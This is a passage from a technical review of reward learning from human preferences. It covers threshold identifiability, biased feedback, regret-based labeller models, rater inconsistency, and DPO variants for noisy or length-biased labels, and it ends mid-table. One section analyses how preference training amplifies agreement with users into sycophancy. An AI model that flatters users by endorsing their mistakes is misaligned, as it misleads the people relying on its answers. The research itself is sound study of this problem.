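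If every case is certain, q is always 0 or 1, and all values of c between 0 and 1 lead to the same decisions. Laidlaw and Russell proved that no algorithm can then learn c reliably from any number of decisions. With enough doubtful cases, the threshold becomes visible. To estimate c within ε, with a probability of error of at most α, it is enough to observe

log(2/α) / (dε)

decisions, where d measures how common cases with q near c are. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then d = 1, and 74 decisions are enough to find c within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If borderline cases are a tenth as common, it takes about 740. No method can do better by more than a constant factor.

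The result extends to some doctors who make systematic errors. Suppose a doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate and ignores the electrocardiogram. To someone who has read the electrocardiogram, her decisions look erratic, because she may treat a patient whose risk is 5% and send home one whose risk is 60%. If the researcher calculates each patient's risk from blood pressure and heart rate alone, the doctor's decisions show a clear threshold at her true c. The researcher then needs as many decisions as before to estimate c, with d measured on these new probabilities.

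A researcher who doesn't know what the doctor ignores has to infer both the doctor's method and priorities from the data. Laidlaw and Russell proved that this is possible under a further smoothness condition, though the number of decisions their theorem requires grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. They also give a case in which the condition fails and c cannot be identified.

These guarantees depend on the type of error, so knowing that the doctor's decisions are nearly optimal is not enough. If the probabilities are spread evenly and she treats at 20%, her average loss compared with the best threshold, c, is (0.2 − c)²/2 per patient. If a loss of up to 0.005 counts as nearly optimal, c could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3. A missed heart attack could then be anywhere from 2.3 to 9 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

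The theorems also require her to choose the best decision rule available, given the information she uses. A doctor who overestimates every risk by a factor of two and treats at a perceived 40% makes the same decisions as an accurate doctor who treats at 20%. Her bias would look like a greater fear of missing heart attacks. Laidlaw and Russell note that people may not minimise expected loss as the model assumes, and they leave other models to future work. They prove their results mathematically and report no experiments on human decisions.

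### Intervening on what a person experiences

A person can also be wrong about how her past choices turned out. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies someone who chooses repeatedly among options that succeed at unknown rates. She learns from what she perceives, which may differ from what happened. An observer sees her choices but not the outcomes.

In the simplest form of bias, she perceives a real success as a success with probability u and a real failure as a success with probability v. An option with a true success rate of μ then seems to her to succeed at the rate

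ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

Suppose a restaurant serves a good meal half the time, and a diner remembers every good meal correctly but remembers 40% of the bad ones as good. She will choose like an unbiased diner who gets a good meal there 70% of the time. Biechy and colleagues proved that if the two diners start with the same beliefs and use the same rule for choosing, their sequences of choices have identical probabilities, so an observer who sees only the choices can never tell them apart. Their simulations confirmed that an observer who also saw the outcomes could learn to do so.

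Confirmation bias works differently, because the more confident she is in an option, the less likely she is to register its failures. With positive probability, she sticks with an inferior option forever. Biechy and colleagues propose detecting this bias by making her favoured option fail several times in a row. A person with a strong confirmation bias will keep choosing it after an unbiased person would have given up.

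In one simulation, the person starts by believing that her favoured option succeeds 83% of the time. After 16 forced failures, an unbiased person's estimate falls to 23%, below her estimates of 33% and 38% for the alternatives. If the person is biased and registers none of the failures, her estimate rises to 95%. Biechy and colleagues proved that enough forced failures will separate the two types with any desired reliability, provided that the biased person is confident enough at the start. Their formula gave 260 rounds as sufficient, but 16 were enough in the simulation. A gentler version, which intervenes only when the person chooses the option herself, took 27 rounds.

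The bias in that simulation was extreme. At the person's initial level of confidence, fewer than 3 failures in 10,000 would register. Weaker biases are harder to detect, and for some of them, the simulations did not reach the target within 600 rounds.

Under the simpler bias with v = 0, she always perceives failures correctly, and her only error is missing some successes. She then perceives a forced failure just as an unbiased person would, so forcing failures doesn't help the observer tell the two apart. Whether interventions can identify the bias when v is above zero is an open question.

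Biechy and colleagues did not test the method on people. They consider even 16 failures in a row too disruptive for real use, and they say systems should never fabricate outcomes. The method also depends on a factual standard, since the meal was either good or bad. Researchers can vary the length of an answer and measure precisely how this affects labellers' choices, but that does not show whether the effect is a bias or a preference.

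### Features that people ignore and features they do not value

A demonstrator may also leave out something she cares about because she is busy with other parts of the task. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a person guiding a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee across a table. She concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and the cup's distance from a laptop varies from one demonstration to the next. She may not care about the laptop, or she may care but not have been paying attention to it.

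Merker and colleagues represent attention by giving each feature its own rationality parameter:

P(ξ) ∝ exp( Σ βᵢ wᵢ φᵢ(ξ) )

Here ξ is a trajectory, φᵢ is the total of feature i along it, wᵢ is the weight she gives that feature and βᵢ is how reliably she acts on it. As with the single β and the scale of the reward, only the product βᵢwᵢ affects behaviour. If the product is zero for the laptop, either βᵢ or wᵢ could be zero.

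In their method, the robot names the feature it is uncertain about and asks for more demonstrations. If the person then attends to the laptop, β is no longer zero, and her behaviour reveals w. To find such features, the method measures how much each one varies between demonstrations and compares this with the variation in simulated demonstrations that either pursue the feature or ignore it. It then fits a single set of weights to all the person's demonstrations but uses different values of β for those before and after the request.

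Simulated people gave ten initial demonstrations that neglected one or two features, then up to five more. Asking about the features the method identified generally recovered the reward function better than asking about random ones. The simulated people always attended to the features the robot asked about.

Twelve people then taught a real robot under three conditions, in which the robot gave no guidance, showed its current behaviour, or named the neglected feature. In this study, the robot always identified that feature correctly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the learned reward function improved by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, but became worse by 0.018 when it gave no guidance and by 0.016 when it showed its behaviour. Part of the advantage came from the analysis, which used separate values of β only where the robot had named a feature. When Merker and colleagues used separate values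 in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant.

The researchers also could not test whether the method recognises true indifference, because they had told participants that all four features mattered. Outside the laboratory, a question about the laptop might lead an indifferent person to keep away from it just because the robot had mentioned it. Merker and colleagues suggest that a future version could first ask whether the feature matters at all. That would separate inattention from indifference only if people can report their preferences accurately, and Armstrong and Mindermann's evidence about question order is a reason to doubt that they always can.

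## What preference labellers judge and where they err

A preference label shows which option a labeller chose, but not what she was comparing. If a reward model is trained on a wrong assumption about what labellers compare, it can be inaccurate even when every labeller is careful and unbiased.

### Outcomes or decisions

The labellers in Christiano and colleagues' experiments watched clips of one or two seconds, too short to show most of the consequences of the behaviour. The usual human model assumes that a labeller adds up the rewards within each clip, a total called the partial return, and tends to prefer the clip with the higher one. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead judge the quality of the decisions. They measure this by regret, the value lost over a stretch of behaviour compared with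 acting optimally.

Write ξ for a segment of behaviour and G(ξ) for its partial return. V*(s) is the expected return from acting optimally from state s onwards, and Q*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a first and acting optimally afterwards. Leaving out discounting, the regret of a segment is

regret(ξ) = Σ ( V*(s) − Q*(s, a) )

where the sum runs over the steps in the segment. The two models of a labeller who compares ξ₁ with ξ₂ are

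partial return: P(ξ₁ preferred) = σ( G(ξ₁) − G(ξ₂) )

regret: P(ξ₁ preferred) = σ( regret(ξ₂) − regret(ξ₁) )

If transitions are deterministic, regret simplifies to V*(start) − (G(ξ) + V*(end)). The regret model therefore includes the values of a segment's start and end states, which the partial-return model leaves out.

Suppose a walker receives a reward of −1 for each step until she reaches her goal. One segment shows her taking two steps towards the goal, and another shows her taking two steps away from it. Both have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts an even split. Walking away has a regret of 4, for two wasted steps and two more to undo them, so the regret model predicts that the direct segment is preferred with probability σ(4), or 98%.

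Knox and colleagues also describe two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car speeds towards the wall and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, the car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because the scrape is the only damage either clip shows. It also has much higher regret, because a car that was safe is now about to crash.

The models also treat luck differently. A winning lottery ticket brings a large partial return, but buying it was a bad decision if tickets lose money on average. Knox and colleagues suspect people can judge either way, depending on their instructions and how researchers present the question.

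For a chatbot that gives a single response, the two models are equivalent. Both responses start from the same prompt and end the episode, so each one's regret is the best possible reward for that prompt minus its own reward. The best possible reward cancels when the two regrets are compared. The models can differ in a longer conversation, where a clarifying question may get little immediate reward but lead to a better answer.

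### What goes wrong with the wrong model

Knox and colleagues asked what we could learn from unlimited labels on every pair of equally long segments. They call a model identifiable if every reward function that best fits such labels has the same optimal policies as the true one. The regret model is identifiable with or without random error. A segment has zero regret exactly when all its actions are optimal, so we can learn from the labels which actions are optimal in every state.

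The partial-return model can fail in three ways:

- If labellers never err, their choices may show only the order of the partial returns. As in the earlier example of three outcomes, that order doesn't settle which gambles are worth taking.
- Adding a constant to the reward for every step leaves all the labels unchanged, because equally long segments gain the same amount. In the walker's task, changing the reward per step from −1 to +1 makes it optimal never to reach the goal.
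- If segments last a single step, the labels contain no information about the discount factor.

Skalse and colleagues' more favourable result for noisy comparisons is consistent with this because they assumed a known discount factor and let labellers compare segments of different lengths, which reveals the constant.

A drawback of the regret model is that it assumes labellers can recognise optimal behaviour, in which case their labels already contain the solution to the planning problem. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is less realistic when labellers have little expertise.

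Suppose people judge by regret, but the learner assumes they judge by partial return. With unlimited labels, the learner reproduces their choices by giving each step a reward equal to minus its regret, plus an arbitrary constant. If that constant is zero, the walker's learned reward is 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away, while the true reward is −1 for both.

These numbers do no harm while the goal stays where it is, because they differ from the true reward only by potential shaping with Φ = V*, which doesn't change how policies rank. But if someone moves the goal, the learned reward still favours walking to the old location, whereas the true reward of −1 per step would remain correct. The constant can also cause trouble. If it is 1.5, a step forward earns 1.5 and a step back earns −0.5, so pacing back and forth forever earns more than reaching the goal.

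Neither failure involves a mistake by the labellers. Their labels are accurate answers to a question that the learner has misunderstood.

### The delivery study

Knox and colleagues tested which model describes people better by having online participants judge a delivery van's movements on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50. Each move cost $1 or $2 depending on the road surface, and some squares had coins that earned $1 or roadblocks that cost $1. Participants learned these amounts, drove the van themselves and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-step segments. After the researchers excluded people who misunderstood the task or preferred hitting a sheep, 1,812 labels from 50 people remained.

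| Human model | Prediction loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Every choice equally likely | 0.69 |
| Partial return | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

A loss of 0.57 corresponds to giving each recorded choice a probability of about 57%, and a loss of 0.62 to about 54%. The improvement is modest, and much of what people chose remains unexplained. There is more direct evidence that among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the segment that had improved the van's prospects more (rank correlations of at least 0.3, p < 0.0001).

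The regret model also learned better rewards from small samples. With about 18 to 90 labels, it led to near-optimal driving more often than the partial-return model, but with about 180 or more, both always did. The researchers had collected some of the pairs solely to help the partial-return model, which produced policies worse than random driving without them.

The participants knew the reward function exactly, and the researchers designed the grid so that bad behaviour was easy to spot but the best route was not. People who have to work out for themselves what matters might judge differently.

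### Beliefs about what the agent can do

Regret compares each action with what an optimal agent could achieve, but the system in training may never become optimal. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver but worse for a careless one. A labeller who prefers the cliff road because she expects perfect driving may train a careless car to take it and drive off the edge.

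In their belief-based model, the labeller imagines some policy b that the agent will follow after training. She judges each action by its advantage, A_b(s, a) = Q_b(s, a) − V_b(s), which is how much better the action is than what b would do on average from the same state:

P(ξ₁ preferred) = σ( α Σ₁ γ^t A_b(s, a) − α Σ₂ γ^t A_b(s, a) )

Σ₁ and Σ₂ are sums over the steps of each segment, and α has the same role as β. If b is optimal, this is the regret model. Suppose a safe road is worth 0 and a risky one leads to a junction where one turn earns 10 and the other loses 10. A labeller should prefer the risky road only if the agent will take the turn that earns 10 more than half the time.

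The ideal belief is the one whose labels lead to the best policy that training can produce from the given pairs. Dandekar and colleagues proved that if a labeller's value for one action in one state differs from the ideal by δ, the trained policy loses at most

δ / (1 − γ)

At worst, the policy takes an action that is δ worse each time it reaches that state, and the discounted number of visits cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, a misjudgement of 1 unit can reduce the return by up to 100 units. The proof assumes single-step segments, error-free labels and a learner that follows every label.

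To cover several misjudgements, they set δ to the size of the largest. This works if the misjudgements concern different states. But a labeller who underrates the best action by δ and overrates another action in the same state by δ can prefer the second action even when it is almost 2δ worse.

One experiment tested the effect of wrong beliefs using simulated labellers on a 7-by-7 grid with a goal worth 200 and two cliffs worth −200. The agent moved at random with a fixed probability, and the labellers' belief about that probability could be wrong. The table gives the average return after training.

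| Randomness the labellers assumed | Actual 0 | Actual 0.1 | Actual 0.3 | Actual 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (optimal agent) | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 0.1 | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 0.5 | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Dandekar and colleagues' results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that assuming an optimal agent is often suboptimal. That assumption gave the best return in two of the four columns, including one where the agent was slightly random and an accurate belief did worse. Accurate beliefs gave higher returns when the agent was very random, by 0.37 and 1.09 units.

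One study tested whether such beliefs affect people's labels. Participants compared 15 pairs of clips from a driving simulator. In each pair, one car drove faster and the other more cautiously, but both drove legally. Beforehand, one group watched a video of the car driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched nothing. After attention checks and balancing, each group had 46 of the original 259 participants.

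People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more strongly than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). If we picked one person at random from each group, the chance that the person who had seen the crash was the more cautious would be 31 percentage points higher than the chance that the other person was. Neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video. The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence.

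The result shows that a short video can shift labels. It is less clear that beliefs about the car caused the shift, since seeing a crash might make people more cautious about driving in general. Participants who saw the crash described the car's abilities less favourably, which fits the researchers' explanation but doesn't rule out general caution.

### Errors in labels on chatbot responses

The length-biased labellers in the earlier examples were hypothetical, but researchers suspect that real labellers favour answers that are long, neatly formatted or assertive, or that agree with the user. A correlation between any of these properties and the labels is weak evidence of error, because each property can make an answer better. For example, an answer should agree with a user who is right.

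Better evidence comes from comparing answers of equal merit. For formatting, labellers can compare the same text with and without headings and lists. Assertiveness and agreement can be checked against the facts, because a labeller who prefers a confident falsehood to a hedged truth, or an answer that endorses the user's mistake to one that corrects it, has chosen the less accurate answer. Length is the hardest to test because someone must first decide what counts as padding.

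Sharma and colleagues found in real preference data that labellers were more likely to prefer responses that matched a user's views. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) cite this finding in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, along with an analysis by Shapira and colleagues of how training amplifies such a bias towards agreement.

The main step follows from the exact solution of the penalised objective. Suppose a share p of the reference policy's responses to a prompt agree with the user, and their average learned reward is higher than that of the others by g. To a first approximation, training with penalty weight λ raises the share of agreeing responses by

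p(1 − p)g/λ

With p = 0.5, g = 0.1 and λ = 0.1, the share rises from 50% to about 75%, or exactly 73% if all agreeing responses have the same reward and so do all the others. An average gap this small would be hard to notice in the labels, since it corresponds to a 52.5% majority. The gap could also arise without any bias. If users are usually right, a reward model could learn to treat agreement as a sign of quality and keep rewarding it when they are wrong.

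Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, mention a documented preference for wordy answers among language models used in place of human labellers. This matters to developers who use such models, but it doesn't show that people share the preference.

### Labellers who contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues question whether some labellers have a preference to report at all. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions they have no opinion on, and that the same person may answer differently months later. People also form opinions on the spot from whatever the question's wording brings to mind.

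In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses, Ghafouri and colleagues examined 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges that the same person had rated. The two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 of the pairs. One person gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers then examined 44 cases with identical exchanges and judged that 25 reflected no real preference and 14 reflected opinions formed on the spot. These proportions depend on the researchers' reading of each case and describe only cases already selected for inconsistency.

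In a second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful it would be for a chatbot to answer various prompts. The prompts included three pairs that the researchers considered the same request in different words. A person's two ratings for a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases and by no more than 15 in 70.8%. One person rated a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 in one wording and 0 in the other.

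Ghafouri and colleagues argue that contradictions like these are not random errors that average out, because the less consistent half of the PluriHarms labellers rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half did. They report that filtering out highly inconsistent labellers flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

That figure needs care because the data are ratings of single prompts, not comparisons between responses. Inconsistency is also measured from ratings of different prompts, not repeated ratings of the same one. The measure divides the spread of a person's ratings across prompts on one theme, such as self-harm or privacy, by the spread expected from a random selection of her ratings. Someone who rates a mild question about burglary at 20 and a detailed break-in plan at 90 has a large spread because she distinguishes between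 them. The ratio could therefore be high for discerning raters as well as inconsistent ones.

The appendix describes a simulation in which five labellers at a time voted on each prompt, with 50 as the threshold for harm. Compared with votes from the whole pool, using only the more consistent half changed the result for 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half changed it for 11. Much of the effect may therefore come from splitting a pool whose members disagree, regardless of which half is kept.

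The less consistent labellers, by this measure, were more permissive, so removing them would make a system stricter, but the correlation doesn't show that it would be more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering produces better reward models. They also point out that consistency checks miss a labeller who reliably applies her own meaning of "helpful", such as "comforting" when the designers meant "informative".

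### Labellers under strain

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose another source of shared error, a lasting change in labellers' emotional state. People who spend weeks reading about abuse and self-harm might come to prefer responses that offer immediate, unconditional comfort. If many labellers work under the same conditions, their preferences could shift together, and measuring how often they agree would not reveal the shift.

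Suppose a fraction f of labels come from labellers in such a state, and the state raises their probability of choosing the comforting response by d. The overall probability then rises by f × d. With f = 0.2 and d = 0.15, an even split becomes 53 to 47, which adds 0.12 to the learned reward gap. At λ = 0.1, this multiplies the trained policy's odds of giving the comforting response by about 3.3.

Correlation between labellers doesn't change the average shift, but it makes any estimate of the shift less precise. If labellers work in groups of 200 and the correlation within a group is 0.1, then 1,000 labels from 1,000 people contain about as much information as 48 independent ones.

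All these numbers are illustrative. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and nobody has shown that such strain changes preference labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk therefore offer an audit framework with five predictions. One is that a labeller's preference for unconditional comfort grows with her exposure to distressing material. Testing this prediction requires records that companies keep private.

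Other predictions are about how finished chatbots behave, for example that they will be unusually warm mainly towards distressed users. Outsiders can check this, but a company might have designed its chatbot to behave that way. The most informative test would follow the same labellers over time, controlling for changes in topics and instructions, and stable labels would count against the hypothesis.

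### Whether comparisons are less biased than ratings

Much of the evidence of labeller inconsistency comes from ratings, whereas most reward models learn from comparisons. One clear advantage of comparisons is that a severe labeller who takes 20 points off every response makes the same choices as a lenient one, because the deduction applies to both responses. Comparisons are still affected by a bias towards one of the two responses, such as the longer one.

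*Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compares the two kinds of feedback mathematically. In its main example, true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a response with reward r gets an average rating of r². A response worth 0.5 is therefore rated 0.25 on average, and one worth 0.9 is rated 0.81. This bias preserves the ranking but moves the ratings of poor responses closer together.

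If ratings have this bias and comparisons have none, the learned policy improves faster with comparisons. Its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n with the number of comparisons n, but can shrink as slowly as 1/n^(1/4) with the same number of ratings. Halving the error therefore takes 4 times as many comparisons, but can take 16 times as many ratings.

Ji and colleagues then gave comparisons the same bias. In this biased Bradley-Terry model, the labeller chooses according to the distorted rewards, written h(r):

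P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( h(r(y₁)) − h(r(y₂)) )

The advantage disappeared. For a choice between two options, they proved that ratings need fewer labels than comparisons unless the standard deviation of the rating noise reaches about twice the length of the scale. This result partly reflects the assumed noise in comparisons. With β = 1 and distorted rewards between 0 and 1, labellers prefer the best possible response to the worst only 73% of the time. More reliable labellers would make comparisons more informative.

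Ji and colleagues infer from the practical success of comparison-based methods that people's comparisons are probably less biased than their ratings. They did not measure bias in either, and the success could have other causes. They also assume that bias never reverses the true ranking, so their results do not cover labellers who prefer a worse answer because it is longer.

Psychologists have found that people sometimes choose A over B in a direct comparison but give B the higher rating, as Ghafouri and colleagues mention. In such cases the form of the question affects the answer, so neither comparisons nor ratings can serve as a neutral check on the other.

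### When a label counts as an error

Calling a label mistaken requires a standard, which so far has been the reward that "the person" would endorse on reflection. The philosopher Steve Coyne argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) that developers rarely make clear whose judgment should set the standard. He distinguishes three roles for labellers. As extensions of the designers, they apply the designers' views to cases the designers have no time to judge. As evidence, they help establish something independent of the designers, either a fact or what a community thinks. As authorities, they have a right to decide because they represent the people the system will affect.

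A shared taste for long answers is an error in some of these roles but not in others.

| Role of the labellers | What makes a label correct | Is a shared taste for length an error? |
|---|---|---|
| Extension of the designers | The designers would have chosen the same | Yes, unless the designers share it |
| Evidence about a fact | It matches the fact | Yes, if it leads them to the wrong answer |
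| Evidence about a community's views | It reflects those views | Only if the community doesn't share it |
| Authority | The labellers are representative and their decision is reasonable | Not in itself |

The right way to check labels also depends on the labellers' role. Comparing labels with the designers' answers suits labellers who extend the designers' views. Measuring agreement between labellers suits that role and the role of providing evidence about facts. Neither check suits the other two roles, in which disagreement may accurately reflect the population. Removing the more permissive labellers from PluriHarms might improve the data if they misjudge facts about harm, but if they are there as representatives, removing them excludes part of the public.

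Coyne finds that published projects give labellers different roles. In 2022, OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning their model to their own preferences, and they selected labellers by how well they agreed with the researchers' own labels. In the same year, Anthropic's researchers mostly let labellers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, which Coyne reads as treating the labellers as evidence. But they also discussed hard cases with labellers in a shared channel, which he thinks made the labellers' judgment less independent.

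Unclear instructions can lead labellers to take different roles within a single dataset. OpenAI asked labellers to make sure responses were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without specifying by whose standard. One labeller might apply company policy, another her own values and a third what she thinks most people believe. Coyne suggests that this may partly explain why labellers often agree so little. He recommends that developers split labelling into separate questions and choose a role for each. For example, experts could judge whether an answer is true, while a representative sample of the public judges whether it is offensive.

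## Training on preference labels known to be biased

Suppose developers have settled whose judgment counts and concluded that their labellers' preference for long answers is an error. They may already have 100,000 labels that contain this error, and new labels are expensive. Developers can use several methods to try to train a good policy on the biased labels. These methods differ mainly in what developers must know about the error.

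### Losses that assume random flips

The least demanding methods need only a flip rate ε, the probability that the dataset records the opposite of the labeller's choice. Write d for the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and ℓ(d) = −log σ(d) for the usual loss. Luo and colleagues tested two ways of using ε. Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, treats each label as weak evidence for the opposite verdict too:

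(1 − ε) ℓ(d) + ε ℓ(−d)

Robust DPO, which Chowdhury and colleagues proposed in 2024, subtracts what the flipped labels contribute on average:

( (1 − ε) ℓ(d) − ε ℓ(−d) ) / (1 − 2ε)

If there are unlimited labels and a share q of them favours A, conservative DPO learns the gap at which σ(gap) = (1 − 2ε)q + ε, and robust DPO learns the gap at which σ(gap) = (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε). The table applies both methods to the opening example, where A is 1 unit better than the longer answer B. Here the developers know that 10% of each group's labels are flipped.

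| Learned gap, A minus B | Plain DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error only | 0.78 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Random error plus 1.5 units for length | −0.40 | −0.32 | −0.50 |

Flips shrink the gap, and conservative DPO shrinks it further. Robust DPO undoes the flips exactly, so with length-biased labellers it restores the full effect of their bias. No flip rate ε below one half can change the gap's sign, because the corrected share is below one half whenever q is. Developers who raised ε to 30% because they suspected a problem with these labels would do more damage. Applied to the biased labellers' own 38%, that setting gives a gap of −1.4.

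Reliability-weighted DPO, Luo and colleagues' own method, doesn't need the flip rate. It gives each label a weight w between 0 and 1 and sets the probability of the recorded label at

w p + (1 − w)(1 − p)

where p is the probability of that verdict under the policy's implied rewards. A weight of 1 trusts the label, one half ignores it and 0 reverses it. Training starts with an ordinary DPO fit and every weight at 1. It then lowers the weights of labels that clearly contradict the fit, retrains the policy and repeats. A penalty discourages low weights, but it has a ceiling, so a label that the fit contradicts strongly enough can end up reversed.

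Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 comparisons, some with labels flipped at random. A separate reward model then compared each policy's answers with those of a DPO policy trained on the unflipped labels. A score of 50% means the two were equally good.

| Labels flipped | Plain DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO | Reliability-weighted DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
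| 10% | 45.9% | 43.9% | 49.4% | 53.4% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 36.6% | 46.6% | 53.7% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 29.9% | 40.0% | 55.1% |

Conservative DPO did worse than plain DPO even when given the true flip rate, as the arithmetic above suggests. Reliability weighting did impressively well, but only partly because it found flipped labels. It also scored 52.8% on data with no flipped labels. When the data did contain flips, it lowered the weights of about 30% of the flipped labels and 11% to 13% of the others.

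Label flips that depend on a feature of the responses are much harder to correct. In simulations with such flips, the learned preference direction was 32 degrees from the true one under reliability weighting and 34 degrees under plain DPO. Training on the true labels brought it within 9 degrees.

The method relies on its first fit to identify suspect labels. Reversing every label and replacing every weight w with 1 − w leaves the probability of the data unchanged, so only the initial assumption that the labels are trustworthy determines whether the method favours them or their reversals. Among the length-biased labellers, the labels that look flipped are the correct ones, so lowering their weights pushes the learned gap further below −0.5.

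### A separate β for each comparison

Developers who can tell which labels are likely to be wrong can give those labels less influence. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set the rationality parameter separately for each label:

β = σ( s(τ − D) )

D is a language model's estimate, from 0 to 1, that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. The threshold τ sets the value of D around which trust in the label falls, and s sets how abruptly it falls. Horter and colleagues write θ and k for τ and s. In their main experiment s was 30 and τ was 0.4, so the formula worked almost like a switch, with β dropping from 0.95 at D = 0.3 to 0.05 at D = 0.5.

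Horter and colleagues used questions designed to provoke 29 cognitive biases. A famous question of this type describes Linda, a philosophy graduate concerned about discrimination, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Many people choose the second option, although it cannot be more likely than the first. For each question, they paired the least biased option with the most biased one, then simulated three labels favouring the most biased option and one favouring the least biased. They trained a reward model on these labels, used it to train a 7-billion-parameter language model, and tested that model on 2,900 new questions.

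Before training, the language model chose the correct option 42.4% of the time. The next table shows its accuracy after training on each of three mixtures of labels.

| Correct labels : biased labels | Fixed β = 1 | β set for each label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 1 : 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 1 : 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

With the 1:3 mixture, fixed β values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 also left accuracy at about 2%, as did random values. This is unsurprising, because a common β only rescales the learned gaps.

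When the reward gap between two options is near zero, each label pushes the reward model towards the option it favours in proportion to the label's β. The model therefore ranks the correct option higher if and only if the labels favouring it have the larger total β. With one correct label at β = 1 and three biased labels that share the same β, that β must be below one third. Because β cannot be negative, lowering it can remove a biased label's influence but cannot turn the label into evidence for the other option. If every label on a question were biased, no choice of β would produce the right answer. All the information about which option is better comes from the correct quarter of the labels, and accuracy fell as their share fell.

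The argument also explains why D has to describe the chosen answer. In a smaller test, Horter and colleagues let β depend only on how likely the question was to provoke bias. Correct and biased labels on the same question then had the same β, so the majority label determined the learned preference, and accuracy was no better than with a fixed β.

Much of the benefit comes from the language model that estimates D. It identified the more biased option 82.2% of the time, after a calibration step that reversed its judgements on types of bias where it was usually wrong. Calibration used 20 examples with known answers for each type of bias, or 580 in all, and Horter and colleagues also tuned s and τ on known answers. Accuracy after training was over 80 percentage points higher than with the fixed β for the 21 types where the estimates were more than 85% accurate, but at most 1 point higher for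 the four types where they were close to guesses. Horter and colleagues did not compare their method with the obvious alternative of discarding the simulated labels and training on the language model's own judgements. Those judgements were right far more often than the labels, only 25% of which were correct.

The method would be riskier for a bias such as favouring longer answers, because the favoured answer is sometimes the better one. Suppose the language model flags every label that prefers the longer answer, and β is 0.05 for flagged labels and 1 for the rest. The true gap between the better and the worse answer is 1 in both rows below.

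| Learned gap, better minus worse | β = 1 for all labels | β = 0.05 when the longer answer won |
|---|---|---|
| Better answer is shorter | −0.5 | 3.1 |
| Better answer is longer | 2.5 | −0.8 |

Discounting corrects the first pair but introduces an error in the second. This error could not occur in Horter and colleagues' data because one option was always the biased one. Avoiding it requires estimating how much of a win the bias explains and subtracting that amount.

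### A bias term for each labeller

Bias-Adjusted DPO makes this subtraction for an attribute that the developers declare, such as being long. Write u for the implied reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, as in DPO. The loss for a label from labeller k is

−log σ(u + b), with b = θ_k (δ(y⁺) − δ(y⁻))

where θ_k is again the labeller's bias and δ marks responses with the attribute. In training, each label has the weight σ(−u − b) instead of DPO's σ(−u). A win for the long answer has a positive b and counts for less, a win against the bias counts for more, and a comparison between answers of equal length counts as it would in DPO.

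In the two-answer example, if the policy's implied gap is at its true value of 1 and θ is 1.5, a label for A has weight σ(0.5) = 0.62 and a label for B has weight σ(−0.5) = 0.38. Since 38% of labels are for A and 62% are for B, the labels for each answer have the same total weight, and training stops at the correct gap. The gap also settles at 1 for pairs where the better answer is longer.

The value 1.5 in Ferrara and colleagues' experiments came from the training procedure, because the labels do not determine the shared level of the bias. The policy started as the reference policy, every θ_k started at zero, and the bias parameters had a much higher learning rate, so they fit the labellers' shared preference before the policy could. The same procedure would also remove a preference for length that was fully justified.

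A separate bias parameter for each labeller changes only when that labeller's comparisons come up, so the estimate of the average bias adjusts slowly. Ferrara and colleagues therefore used either one parameter for the whole pool or a shared average plus a deviation for each labeller. The two versions produced nearly identical policies, so developers who have no record of who made each label can use the single parameter. If they have those records, the deviations help to find the most biased labellers.

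### Planted names and real labellers

To test the method where the right answer was known, Ferrara and colleagues added signatures to the responses in about 7,200 pairs. The first names came from published lists of names that signal a woman or a man, and a Black or a white person. Sixty simulated labellers then judged the pairs, with an average bias of about 1 unit towards women's names and about the same towards Black names. The reference policy used each group of names about equally often. These are the results for a model with 0.5 billion parameters:

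| | Probability of a woman's name | Probability of a Black name |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| DPO | 0.96 | 0.99 |
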